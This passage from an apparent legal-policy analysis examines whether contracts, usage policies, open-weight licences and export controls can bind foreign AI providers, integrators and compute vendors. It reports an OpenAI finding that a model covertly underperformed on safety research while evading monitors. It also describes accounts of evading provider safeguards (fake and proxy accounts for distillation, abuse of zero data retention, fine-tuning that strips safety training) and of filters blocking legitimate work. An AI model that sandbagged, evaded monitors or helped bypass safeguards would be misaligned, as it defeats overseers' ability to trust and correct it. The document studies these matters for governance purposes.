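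From 2 December 2027 the integrator and the US company will need their written agreement. The bank will have to keep logs for at least six months, monitor the tool, tell applicants that it uses it and assess its effects on their fundamental rights. The bank's existing duties under financial law will count towards some of these requirements.

All of this depends on when the integrator first sells the tool. If it does so before December 2027, the new duties do not apply until the tool's design changes significantly. The Act does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, the US company could bring the integrator and the bank under the high-risk rules just by retiring an old model.

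The American clause does not apply to a German bank, but the integrator might sell the same tool to a US agency that lends to small businesses. The March draft would have barred that sale because a French company controls the tool. Under the final clause, the integrator would need to satisfy the terms on foreign control and pass the clause to the US model company. It would probably have to bind the Gulf operator too, since the operator runs the model and handles the loan applications. Nvidia, which might have designed the chips, never touches the data and would have no duties.

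If the integrator used the Chinese open-weight model instead, it would have no model subcontractor to bind by contract. It would still have to answer to the agency for the model's origin, without an attestation from the developer.

The bank could borrow parts of the American clause for its own contract. In the earlier example, news of a break-in at the Gulf data centre could take nine days to reach the bank. Wiley describes the American deadline as 72 hours from a material violation. If the 72 hours start at the violation itself, rather than when the contractor hears of it, the contractor has to give its suppliers much shorter deadlines. With the same wording, the bank could expect the news within three days, provided that the US company and the Gulf operator agreed to those deadlines.

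## Can a buyer bind a foreign model provider?

A foreign model provider owes its customers only what it agreed to in a contract, apart from duties that laws such as the AI Act impose directly. Most customers accept the provider's standard terms, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek publish for businesses that use their models over the internet. These terms cover payment, ownership of the output and what customers may not do, but contain almost nothing about the safety of the model.

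European customers of Anthropic and OpenAI sign with each company's Irish subsidiary. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic Ireland is the seller for customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's Services Agreement makes OpenAI Ireland the seller in the EEA and Switzerland. A French integrator can therefore bring a claim against a European company under Irish law, but the parent company in California is not a party to the contract. DeepSeek's customers deal directly with the company in Hangzhou.

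### Three sets of business terms

In the table, OpenAI's column describes the May 2025 version of its terms. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version from January 2026, so some details may have changed. DeepSeek's column describes its *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 29 April.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
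|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Service will materially match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | "As is" | "As is" |
| Safety testing | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Notice of safety incidents | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Notice of changes to the service | If an update materially reduces functionality | No promise | If a change may affect the customer's rights |
| Audit | Copy of an outside security audit, once a year | No right to audit | No right to audit |
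| Liability cap | Payments over 12 months, with exceptions | Fees over 12 months, except for indemnities | Fees over 12 months |
| Law for an EU customer | Irish | Irish | Mainland Chinese |
| Disputes | Arbitration, remotely or in San Francisco | Arbitration in Dublin | Court for the area of DeepSeek's registered office |

OpenAI and Anthropic attach a separate agreement on personal data, so the missing incident notice concerns failures of the model itself, such as a newly discovered way to bypass its safeguards.

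OpenAI makes the most specific promises of the three. Its documentation warranty covers anything it "makes publicly available" as documentation. If OpenAI published a report on how often a model gives dangerous answers, a customer could argue that the model must perform as reported. OpenAI would probably reply that "documentation" means instructions for using the product. A buyer with any influence could ask OpenAI to settle the point in writing before signing.

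OpenAI's customers may also leave if an update reduces the service's functionality, but this right doesn't cover an update that only makes the model easier to misuse. Customers can leave as well if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, but they must give notice within five business days of the update, even if they find out about the change later.

Anthropic promises to comply with all laws that apply to its provision of the service. A European customer could argue that the AI Act is one of them, so a provider that skips the evaluations required by Article 55 also breaks its contract. The customer would first have to discover the breach, and could then usually recover no more than a year's fees.

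DeepSeek gives customers the least, and its terms have become stricter. Its January 2025 terms offered services to help customers meet their legal obligations (DeepSeek, 2025). The 2026 terms drop that offer. They also make customers jointly liable for losses that their users' misconduct causes DeepSeek, and exclude DeepSeek's liability for leaks caused by hacking or government action. Under the new terms, the model's output "shall not form the basis for further actions or omissions". This is hard to reconcile with using DeepSeek to score loan applicants, since a bank uses the scores to decide whether to lend.

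Unlike the standard contractual clauses (SCCs), none of the three sets of terms gives rights to people like those applicants, and OpenAI expressly rules out third-party beneficiaries.

Researchers who compared published terms more widely found similar gaps. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) analysed 21 documents from generative AI services, mainly consumer terms, as they stood on 6 November 2025. None described the quality of the service or gave any assurance about it. All let the provider change the terms on 30 days' notice and the service with no notice. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) coded the terms of AI providers for ownership, liability, data use and delegation to agents. It repeatedly found clauses that gave customers rights in the output but disclaimed any warranty for it. Both studies cover only published terms, so they can't show what large customers negotiate in private.

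### What buyers ask for

Lawyers tell buyers to ask for much more. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends:

- a warranty that the output is accurate and free of known biases;
- notice of model updates and safety incidents;
- a right to run red-team tests, in which testers try to make the system misbehave;
- a right to return to an earlier version of the model;
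- a right to leave after a safety failure;
- flow-down duties for the vendor's own suppliers, with the vendor answering for their mistakes.

The same guide warns that a vendor may refuse to cover losses from biased or inaccurate output. It suggests that the buyer use this refusal as leverage to negotiate a smaller commitment, such as bias detection or human review.

Few customers can bargain with the largest providers. OpenAI's agreement, for example, cancels any terms that a customer attaches to its purchase order. Suppose the French integrator pays €60,000 a year for access to the US model, and the German bank insists on a warranty worth up to €1 million. If a fault in the model then costs the bank €1 million, the integrator owes the full amount and can normally recover at most €60,000 from the provider. The integrator can refuse the bank's terms and perhaps lose the sale, or accept them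 and carry the risk itself. If it accepts, the bank can still recover only what the integrator is able to pay.

Trade secrecy limits what a buyer can learn even when a provider is willing to share. OpenAI treats its yearly audit report as confidential and lets the integrator pass it only to affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it. That list leaves out customers such as the bank, which would have to ask OpenAI for permission or become a direct customer. The report also covers OpenAI's security controls, not how its models behave. The same is true of the reports in Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, which follow a common security standard called SOC 2. Providers have some good reasons for secrecy, since rivals could copy their methods and attackers could learn from detailed test results. But those reasons don't explain why a bank should not see a security report that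 the integrator already has.

Buyers also struggle to say what they need. Reed and colleagues note that a provider can document the known biases in its training data, but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The bank cannot name the weaknesses that matter either, and a request for "all relevant safety information" is so vague that a provider could satisfy it with marketing material. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on what information to obtain. This would make it harder for suppliers to refuse, though it would not oblige them to hand anything over. A small bank could use the guidance without first understanding the model.

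### Promises about agents

Companies that face penalties for a supplier's mistakes usually negotiate for information and promises about performance. Reed and colleagues would expect AI contracts to develop the same way and eventually become an industry norm. But they think providers will resist such terms for AI agents, because the main risk is that an agent does something unexpected and unwanted, which nobody can predict well.

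Microsoft funded the research, and the argument suits companies that sell AI, but the terms on offer support it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agentic features do on their behalf. They also require customers to set appropriate limits on the agents and review their actions.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why a provider might be reluctant to be bound. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its offices, where Claude lost money by selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent as chief executive, and the results in its offices improved substantially. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters,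 it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. If Anthropic had relied on its own trial to promise the newspaper that the system would run the machine competently, it would have broken that promise.

A provider also cannot honestly certify that a model is free of faults that its own tests and monitors miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that one of the company's models had covertly done worse work on some safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

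A model provider could still promise to pay for hidden faults. Carmakers guarantee new cars against hidden defects because they know roughly how many will fail and can add the cost to the price. A model provider has no comparable failure record for a model it released last month, and a single fault can affect every customer at once. A general guarantee that an agent will behave well would therefore be very expensive, and providers might not offer one at all.

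Buyers have a better chance with promises about things the provider controls, such as running certain tests, sharing the results, reporting serious faults within a few days of learning about them, and keeping an old version available for a while. The National Law Review guide partly does this by asking for output free of "known" biases. Limiting the warranty to known biases makes it easier to give, but it also gives the provider a reason not to look for them, so the contract also needs to require the provider to test.

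Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the company that trains the model, the company that builds the system and the company that uses it. They conclude that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility that is split among all three.

### DeepSeek and the European regulators

A European customer with a complaint against DeepSeek would have to sue in China under Chinese law. The customer may also not be free to test the product thoroughly. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek Legal Considerations for Enterprise Users* (2025) noted that DeepSeek's general terms of use banned "unfair competition behaviors", which the company could read as a ban on benchmarking. The terms for developers incorporate the general terms.

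Data protection regulators have acted without relying on those contracts. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of German users' data to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw its app from German app stores. When DeepSeek did none of these, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which left the two companies to decide whether to remove it.

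Kamp complained that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had equivalent protection in China. Ireland's regulator had made a similar finding against TikTok a few weeks earlier. Regulators can fine TikTok's large European business, but DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so Kamp turned to the American companies that run the app stores Germans use. This approach works only when a provider sells through an app. App stores have no control over a French integrator that calls DeepSeek's models from its own software.

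That integrator would be an exporter of personal data and would need a safeguard such as SCCs. DeepSeek's developer terms contain no such clauses and instead require customers to get consent, or find another legal basis, before passing on their users' personal data. Even if DeepSeek agreed to sign SCCs, the integrator would have to show that the loan applicants' data was safe in China, which TikTok could not do despite having far more money and lawyers. For a European bank's credit tool, data protection law may therefore rule out DeepSeek's online service before the parties negotiate a safety clause.

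### No seller to bind

The integrator could avoid the transfer by downloading an open-weight model and running it in France, but it would then have no supplier of the model in the ordinary sense. It would sign no order and pay no fees, so it could not threaten to take its business elsewhere, and a liability cap of twelve months' fees would be zero.

The licence is still a contract of sorts, but it mainly protects the developer. One DeepSeek model licence, quoted by ConductAtlas, applies Chinese law to disputes and gives exclusive jurisdiction to the courts where DeepSeek is based. An integrator that discovered a dangerous fault could sue in Hangzhou, but it would struggle to identify a promise that DeepSeek had broken.

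The integrator controls its own copy of the model, so the bank can ask it for the promises a provider would otherwise give, such as tests on the bank's own cases and advance notice of new versions. The bank can enforce these promises against the integrator, which is a company in the EU. The bank is in a weaker position with a closed model, because the integrator can only pass on what the provider tells it.

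The integrator still can't say much about how the developer trained the model, or whether someone planted a hidden behaviour in it that ordinary tests would not trigger. It also has to follow public news to learn of faults that others discover. A small French integrator may be unable to pay for a serious failure. The National Law Review guide recommends that vendors disclose their open-source components, investigate them properly and accept liability for them. It also recommends insurance that names the customer as an additional insured, which matters more here because there is no large provider behind the integrator.

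### Where buyers have won better terms

A large customer can negotiate changes to a provider's standard terms. Under OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form overrides the standard terms, and most later changes to those terms do not affect it. A buyer can use the order form to require notice of model changes or raise the liability cap. The order form should also state that it prevails over OpenAI's *Service terms*, because those include a clause giving them priority over a customer's agreement if the two conflict.

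The concessions big companies obtain this way are mostly secret. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported a three-year contract under which the software company ServiceNow builds OpenAI's models into its products, but the companies did not disclose the terms. ServiceNow may have won strong safety promises or none, and its customers cannot easily tell which. Concessions that one buyer negotiates privately also do not help other buyers.

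Public buyers publish more about their contracts than private buyers do. A clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA) overrides vendors' standard terms for many agencies at once, and the European Commission got Microsoft to revise its contract for Microsoft 365. OpenAI has a separate version of its agreement for buyers who use GSA's catalogue, but it keeps common restrictions such as the ban on reverse engineering.

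Providers can improve their terms for everyone, as they have done on copyright. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* says Anthropic followed companies including IBM and Google in offering to cover business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, with exceptions. OpenAI does not apply its liability cap to this cover. Competition probably helped, since customers can easily compare indemnities. Copyright is also an easier risk to insure than safety, because somebody sues, a court awards a sum and the provider pays it, while many safety failures never produce such a clear claim.

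Sector rules have the best record of getting suppliers to accept a buyer's terms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it regulates to ensure that outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm and its auditors access to data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, these rules led outsourcing suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act puts similar duties on the German bank, which needs audit and exit rights in its contracts for technology that supports important functions. US privacy law requires hospitals to have a contract with their suppliers covering protected patient information, so OpenAI offers a healthcare addendum and bars customers from entering such information unless they have signed it. OpenAI (2025) also supplies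 a ready-made addendum for personal data.

Like the EU's ban on data transfers, these rules put the duty on the buyer, so a supplier that refuses the required terms loses a whole industry, not just one customer. But the rules were written for ordinary outsourcing and barely cover testing a model for dangerous behaviour. Even if a supplier opens its premises to an auditor, the auditor has no agreed way to judge the model.

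UK regulators can also reach some suppliers directly, without going through the buyers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A designated company must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and take part in incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. They also warn that a foreign provider's government may object. British regulators plan to work with the provider's home regulator, which should go well if that country already regulates the company similarly. Otherwise, Reed and colleagues advise caution.

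## Can a model provider bind the businesses that deploy its model?

Model providers demand a good deal from their customers but promise them little about safety. A provider that runs its own model can enforce its rules without a court, because every request passes through its computers and it can close the customer's account. Customers can weaken that power by hiding who they are, and a provider gives it up when it publishes the model's weights.

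### How a usage policy works

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model and sometimes what they must do. Providers usually keep it separate from the main contract, which incorporates it by reference. The policy is then part of the contract, and a provider can change the rules for many customers at once by editing one web page. Anthropic tells customers in its *Usage Policy* that it will update the rules as its technology and the risks change.

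Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits inputs to its products. That includes businesses that build on its Claude model, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company or an authorised reseller, and end users of other firms' products that use Claude. Some bans apply to everyone, such as those on developing weapons, disrupting power grids and writing malware. Other rules apply only to high-risk uses, including medical advice, hiring and credit.

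Privity makes it hard to bind end users directly. Someone who types a question into a bank's chatbot may have no contract with Anthropic, which would then struggle to sue them for breaking its policy. The provider can instead use an ordinary flow-down clause, which requires the business to include the rules in its own terms with users. It can also treat a user's breach as the business's own and close the business's account, which requires no contract with the user. Anthropic's country rules allow for this, because a business may not give end users access that those rules forbid. Anthropic and OpenAI also make customers responsible for what their AI agents do.

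Suppose the German bank's credit tool runs on Claude. Credit scoring for lending decisions is a high-risk use, so a qualified person with authority to change the score must review it before the bank acts on it. The bank must also tell the applicant that it used AI. The policy waives the review for a few favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals.

The AI Act will not require the bank to tell applicants about the tool until December 2027 at the earliest. On this point, an American company's standard terms require more of a German bank than the AI Act does today, although the GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions. But only Anthropic can enforce its terms, so the applicants would depend on it to discipline a paying customer on behalf of people it has no relationship with.

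### Enforcement without a court

Anthropic monitors use of its products. If it "suspect[s]" a breach, it may warn the customer, slow, limit or suspend its access, or close the account. A provider can act on suspicion the same day and leave the customer to dispute the decision afterwards, whereas a buyer who suspects the provider of a breach has to bring a claim and prove it. Automatic filters also block some outputs before anyone reviews the account. Customers with a legitimate need in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for looser filters.

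Safeguards also burden honest customers. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for guardrails on its Claude Fable model that users could not see, and made them visible. Users now get a notice when Anthropic refuses a request or sends it to a less capable model (WinBuzzer, 2026). Without such notices, the French integrator could unknowingly score some applicants with a model it had never tested. But Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around. In September the company said its next version would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), so the earlier filters had presumably stopped a lot of legitimate work.

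Monitoring also conflicts with confidentiality. Some business customers want zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their requests, and a bank with loan applicants' records has good reason to ask for it. But a provider that doesn't keep requests has trouble spotting a pattern of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways state-linked researchers evaded the company's controls. Axios reports that Anthropic has introduced safeguards that it says protect businesses equally well while letting it police misuse, but the bank would have to rely on the company's claim.

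Some breaches are hard to detect from a model's conversations. Anthropic requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but Claude had stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

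The rule on human review of credit scores is even harder to police. Anthropic's computers receive an applicant's details and return a score. A loan officer may then consider the score carefully or approve it unread, and Anthropic cannot see which. The provider has to rely on its customers' self-attestation for anything that happens outside the model, just as customers rely on the provider's self-attestation about how it tested the model.

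### Countries, owners and proxy accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It also treats Russia and Iran as unsupported countries. These rules also affect integrators. The French firm could not sell its credit tool to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese bank, so it has to know who owns its customers.

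Country rules are crude, but a provider can apply them without judging what a customer intends. Anthropic describes researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to study toxins, work that could lead to medicines or to weapons. Its biological filter targets help with known weapons, so by design it let most of this work through. In May 2026 the company closed the researchers' accounts because they had broken its country rules.

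The largest test of these rules is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to train models on Claude's outputs without permission, and the company says Chinese laboratories have done so on a huge scale through fake accounts. Its published counts of exchanges, each a request and a response, cover periods of different lengths:

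| Laboratory | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
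| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic made a separate accusation against Alibaba in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that this accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Closing accounts did not stop the copying. Proxy services, which resell access to customers the provider would refuse, open new accounts as fast as the provider closes old ones. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. These services spread their accounts across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms, so Anthropic also needs the cloud companies' help to find them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool.

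A contract claim would not have helped much either. A lab that uses accounts with false names and stolen cards has not signed anything under its own name. Some labs may have no contract to breach. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from outside data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries. MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations.

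Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own models' output. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, mostly through accounts that appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If this is right, a business that had carefully checked Moonshot's terms would still have been wrong about which company was handling its data. It would also have been using Claude, even though Anthropic had refused to serve Moonshot.

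### The replies from China

TechInformed reported that none of the three labs accused in February had responded publicly by publication. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

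On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese firms of copying American models. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Beijing had already made a counter-accusation in July, which AFP reported in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

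The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate. But this does not answer the charge that the labs used fake accounts to get around a ban. The evidence for that charge is mostly in Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. The charge has some outside support. Anthropic says companies that saw the same activity on their own platforms corroborated some of its February findings, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September.

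It is less certain how much the copying helped. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Researchers replied that there was no evidence that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model this way, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm it either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the gains are uneven. Distillation can greatly improve a skill that a lab has not yet learned to train, but most of it is fairly benign data processing. The case that the labs broke Anthropic's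 terms is therefore stronger than the case that their models depend on the copying.

Copying matters for safety because the usage policy does not apply to the copy. Anthropic adds that, in its own research, a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations barely touch on those subjects. The company also has a commercial interest in this argument, but a lab that has trained its own model on Claude's answers has no provider monitoring how that model is used.

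Technical changes seem to have worked better than bans. Anthropic now makes Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training, and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that, in Anthropic's early results, these safeguards cut the data copiers could collect by 90% to 99%. They also required some developers to update their software, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

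Stronger safeguards at one provider can also lead copiers to switch to another provider's models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Some companies may hold back even without contractual restrictions. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

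### Open-weight licences

Once a customer has downloaded a model, the provider can no longer monitor its use or cut off access by closing an account, so the licence is its only remaining tool. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models incorporates by reference an acceptable use policy that bans uses such as weapons development and fraud. The licence also gives companies based in the EU no right to use the models that handle images as well as text, although Europeans may use products that others build with them. The French integrator could not build its tool on these models, but an American integrator could build the same tool and sell it to the German bank.

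Anyone who passes on Llama's weights must include a copy of the licence. Someone who strips out the licence and uploads the weights elsewhere breaks their own agreement with Meta, but the people who download that copy may never have agreed to its terms.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that AI developers probably cannot use copyright to fill this gap under American law. Copyright binds even people who have signed nothing, so a software company can sue a stranger who uses its code without permission. But copyright requires a human author, and a training process, not a person, sets a model's weights. Even if a person counted as the author, the weights are probably functional objects that copyright does not protect. A developer probably does not own its model's outputs either.

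If Henderson and Lemley are right, the use restrictions are ordinary contract terms. The developer can enforce them only against someone who agreed to them, and would normally have to prove a loss. If a stranger uses a downloaded model to run a fraud, the victims lose money but the developer may lose nothing. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law may override some of these contract claims. They found that no developer had gone to court to enforce such terms by late 2024, although some had suspended accounts.

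The provider of a hosted model can close a customer's account whether or not a court would enforce its policy, but this doesn't stop someone who has downloaded a model's weights. Even so, many companies obey licences that nobody is likely to enforce, because their lawyers, investors and customers check. The French integrator, for example, would not want to tell the bank that it had ignored the licence. This pressure works on firms with a reputation to protect, but criminals will ignore the licence.

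A restriction can also shift legal responsibility even if no one enforces it, as a ban on high-risk uses does for chatbot companies under the AI Act.

Henderson and Lemley do not think courts should simply make the restrictions enforceable. Broad terms can deter honest research and competition, including tests that would expose a model's faults. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those. A statute would bind everyone within a country, whatever contracts they had signed, but it would not apply beyond the border, which is the problem contracts were supposed to solve.

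### When a customer changes the model

A usage policy restricts what people do with a model, but customers can also alter the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The French integrator might fine-tune its Chinese open-weight model on past loan decisions. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that such changes can increase risk by adding abilities or weakening the original safeguards. They cite research in which fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training without the user intending it.

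The AI Act does not specify who is responsible for a modified model. In 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that treat the modifier as a new provider only if the change is significant. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the extra duties in Article 55.

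Very few integrators will modify a model using anywhere near a third of its original training compute. Below that threshold, Orrick reads the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The provider may not know about the change, because the Act does not oblige the modifier to report it. Computing power is also a poor measure of danger, since one paper that Williams and colleagues cite is about cheaply removing a model's safety training.

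Orrick recommends that providers close this gap by contract. The customer would report its modifications, supply documentation, allow audits and pay any fines that its own breach causes. The provider could also limit the kinds of changes the customer may make. An American provider could plausibly get a French integrator to accept such terms for a commercial model. However, a free open-weight model keeps the Act's open-source exemption only if its licence lets people use, modify and pass on the model freely. The Commission accepts reasonable safety terms that forbid uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but has not defined which terms qualify. A developer that required users to report every modification might lose the exemption.

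Williams and colleagues compare three ways of assigning responsibility:

- **Regulate the modifiers.** They could have to test a changed model for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But there are a great many of them around the world, and they may know too little about the original model to test it well.
- **Regulate the original developer.** It could have to build in safeguards that survive modification, or limit the changes that customers can make. It cannot foresee every change, however, and might restrict harmless ones to protect itself.
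- **Rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.** This costs the least and may not be enough.

They recommend guidance now, some duties on original developers to reduce the risks of modification, and targeted rules for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order is sensible because a regulator can supervise a few large developers more easily than thousands of integrators. It fits hosted models best, since a provider that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can test the modified model before anyone uses it.

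This approach fits the Chinese open-weight model badly, because the French integrator is the only firm European regulators can easily reach. The bank could require the integrator to repeat its safety tests after every round of fine-tuning and hand over the results, which is more than the AI Act currently requires of the integrator.

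## Can safety duties reach compute vendors in other countries?

A developer loses control of a model once other people can run it themselves, but those people still need computers. The largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies own that many. Compute vendors could therefore monitor AI companies that a foreign regulator cannot easily reach. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to set out this idea in full. It compares compute vendors to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block illicit payments for governments.

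Proposed safety duties for compute vendors include securing the models they host, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying what customers tell them and cutting off those who break the rules. Little of this has become law, and the existing requirements come mostly from US export controls.

| Duty | What the vendor would do | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Guard the building, network and machines | Article 55 of the EU AI Act puts this on providers of the riskiest models, who can pass it on by contract |
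| Know its customers | Check who they are and who owns them | A US rule of November 2026 requires ownership checks, aimed mainly at Chinese customers |
| Record large training runs | Log each customer's use of computing power | The US proposed this for foreign customers in 2024, then revoked the order behind it |
| Report incidents | Warn customers and authorities | The American purchasing clause covers firms that handle Government Data |
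| Refuse barred users | Close or deny accounts | US export rules restrict service to Chinese companies above a threshold |

### What a data centre operator can see

A vendor can do much of this without reading its customers' data. Its billing records show how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the size of any model the customer could have trained. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, and very few customers rent on that scale.

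Power use and traffic between machines also help distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Heim and colleagues suggest that vendors ask their largest customers to declare what they are doing, then compare the declaration with these signals.

The signals can't show whether a customer tested its model for dangerous abilities or what data it used. To find out, the vendor would have to open the customer's code and data, which vendors' terms generally forbid. Hardware that could prove such facts without revealing anything else is still at an early stage. For now, a vendor could confirm that a large training run took place, but not that the customer took any precautions.

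Customers can also hide what they are doing. Heim and colleagues note that money launderers split one payment into several so that the bank doesn't report it. An AI company could likewise do part of a model's training with one vendor and the rest with another. A vendor can watch for customers using computing power unusually fast, but it cannot count what they use at other vendors.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 led the Commerce Department to propose that American cloud companies identify all their foreign customers and report large foreign training runs. The companies would have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, a flow-down duty backed by statute. A committee that advises the US government on telecommunications objected that identity checks would do little to stop hackers, intrude on privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive.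 Heim and colleagues reply that checks limited to the biggest AI customers would affect only a handful of firms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal.

### What model companies promise about their hosts

Model companies have made some public promises that cover model weights held by other firms. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required the company to document how its models would meet its safety standards even when a partner's environment had different safeguards. Anthropic could keep that promise only if its cloud partners accepted matching terms, and it does not publish its contracts with them.

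That policy's security standard was also not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company. This matters more when the host is abroad, because the local government may be able to send people into the building. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights, and only the highest is meant to withstand the most capable states. The German bank would struggle to find out which level the Gulf data centre meets, because it has no contract with the operator and the US provider has no duty to tell it.

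### How a licence condition becomes a contract term

The United States has more influence over foreign data centres than any customer does, because most of the best AI chips are American designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence and can attach conditions to each licence. The licence holder must give those conditions in writing to the parties they apply to, and may have to get their written acknowledgement.

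A Gulf operator that wants the chips has to accept the American conditions attached to the licence. The licence requirement works like the EU's ban on data transfers. It remains effective after the first sale because the operator will also want the next generation of chips.

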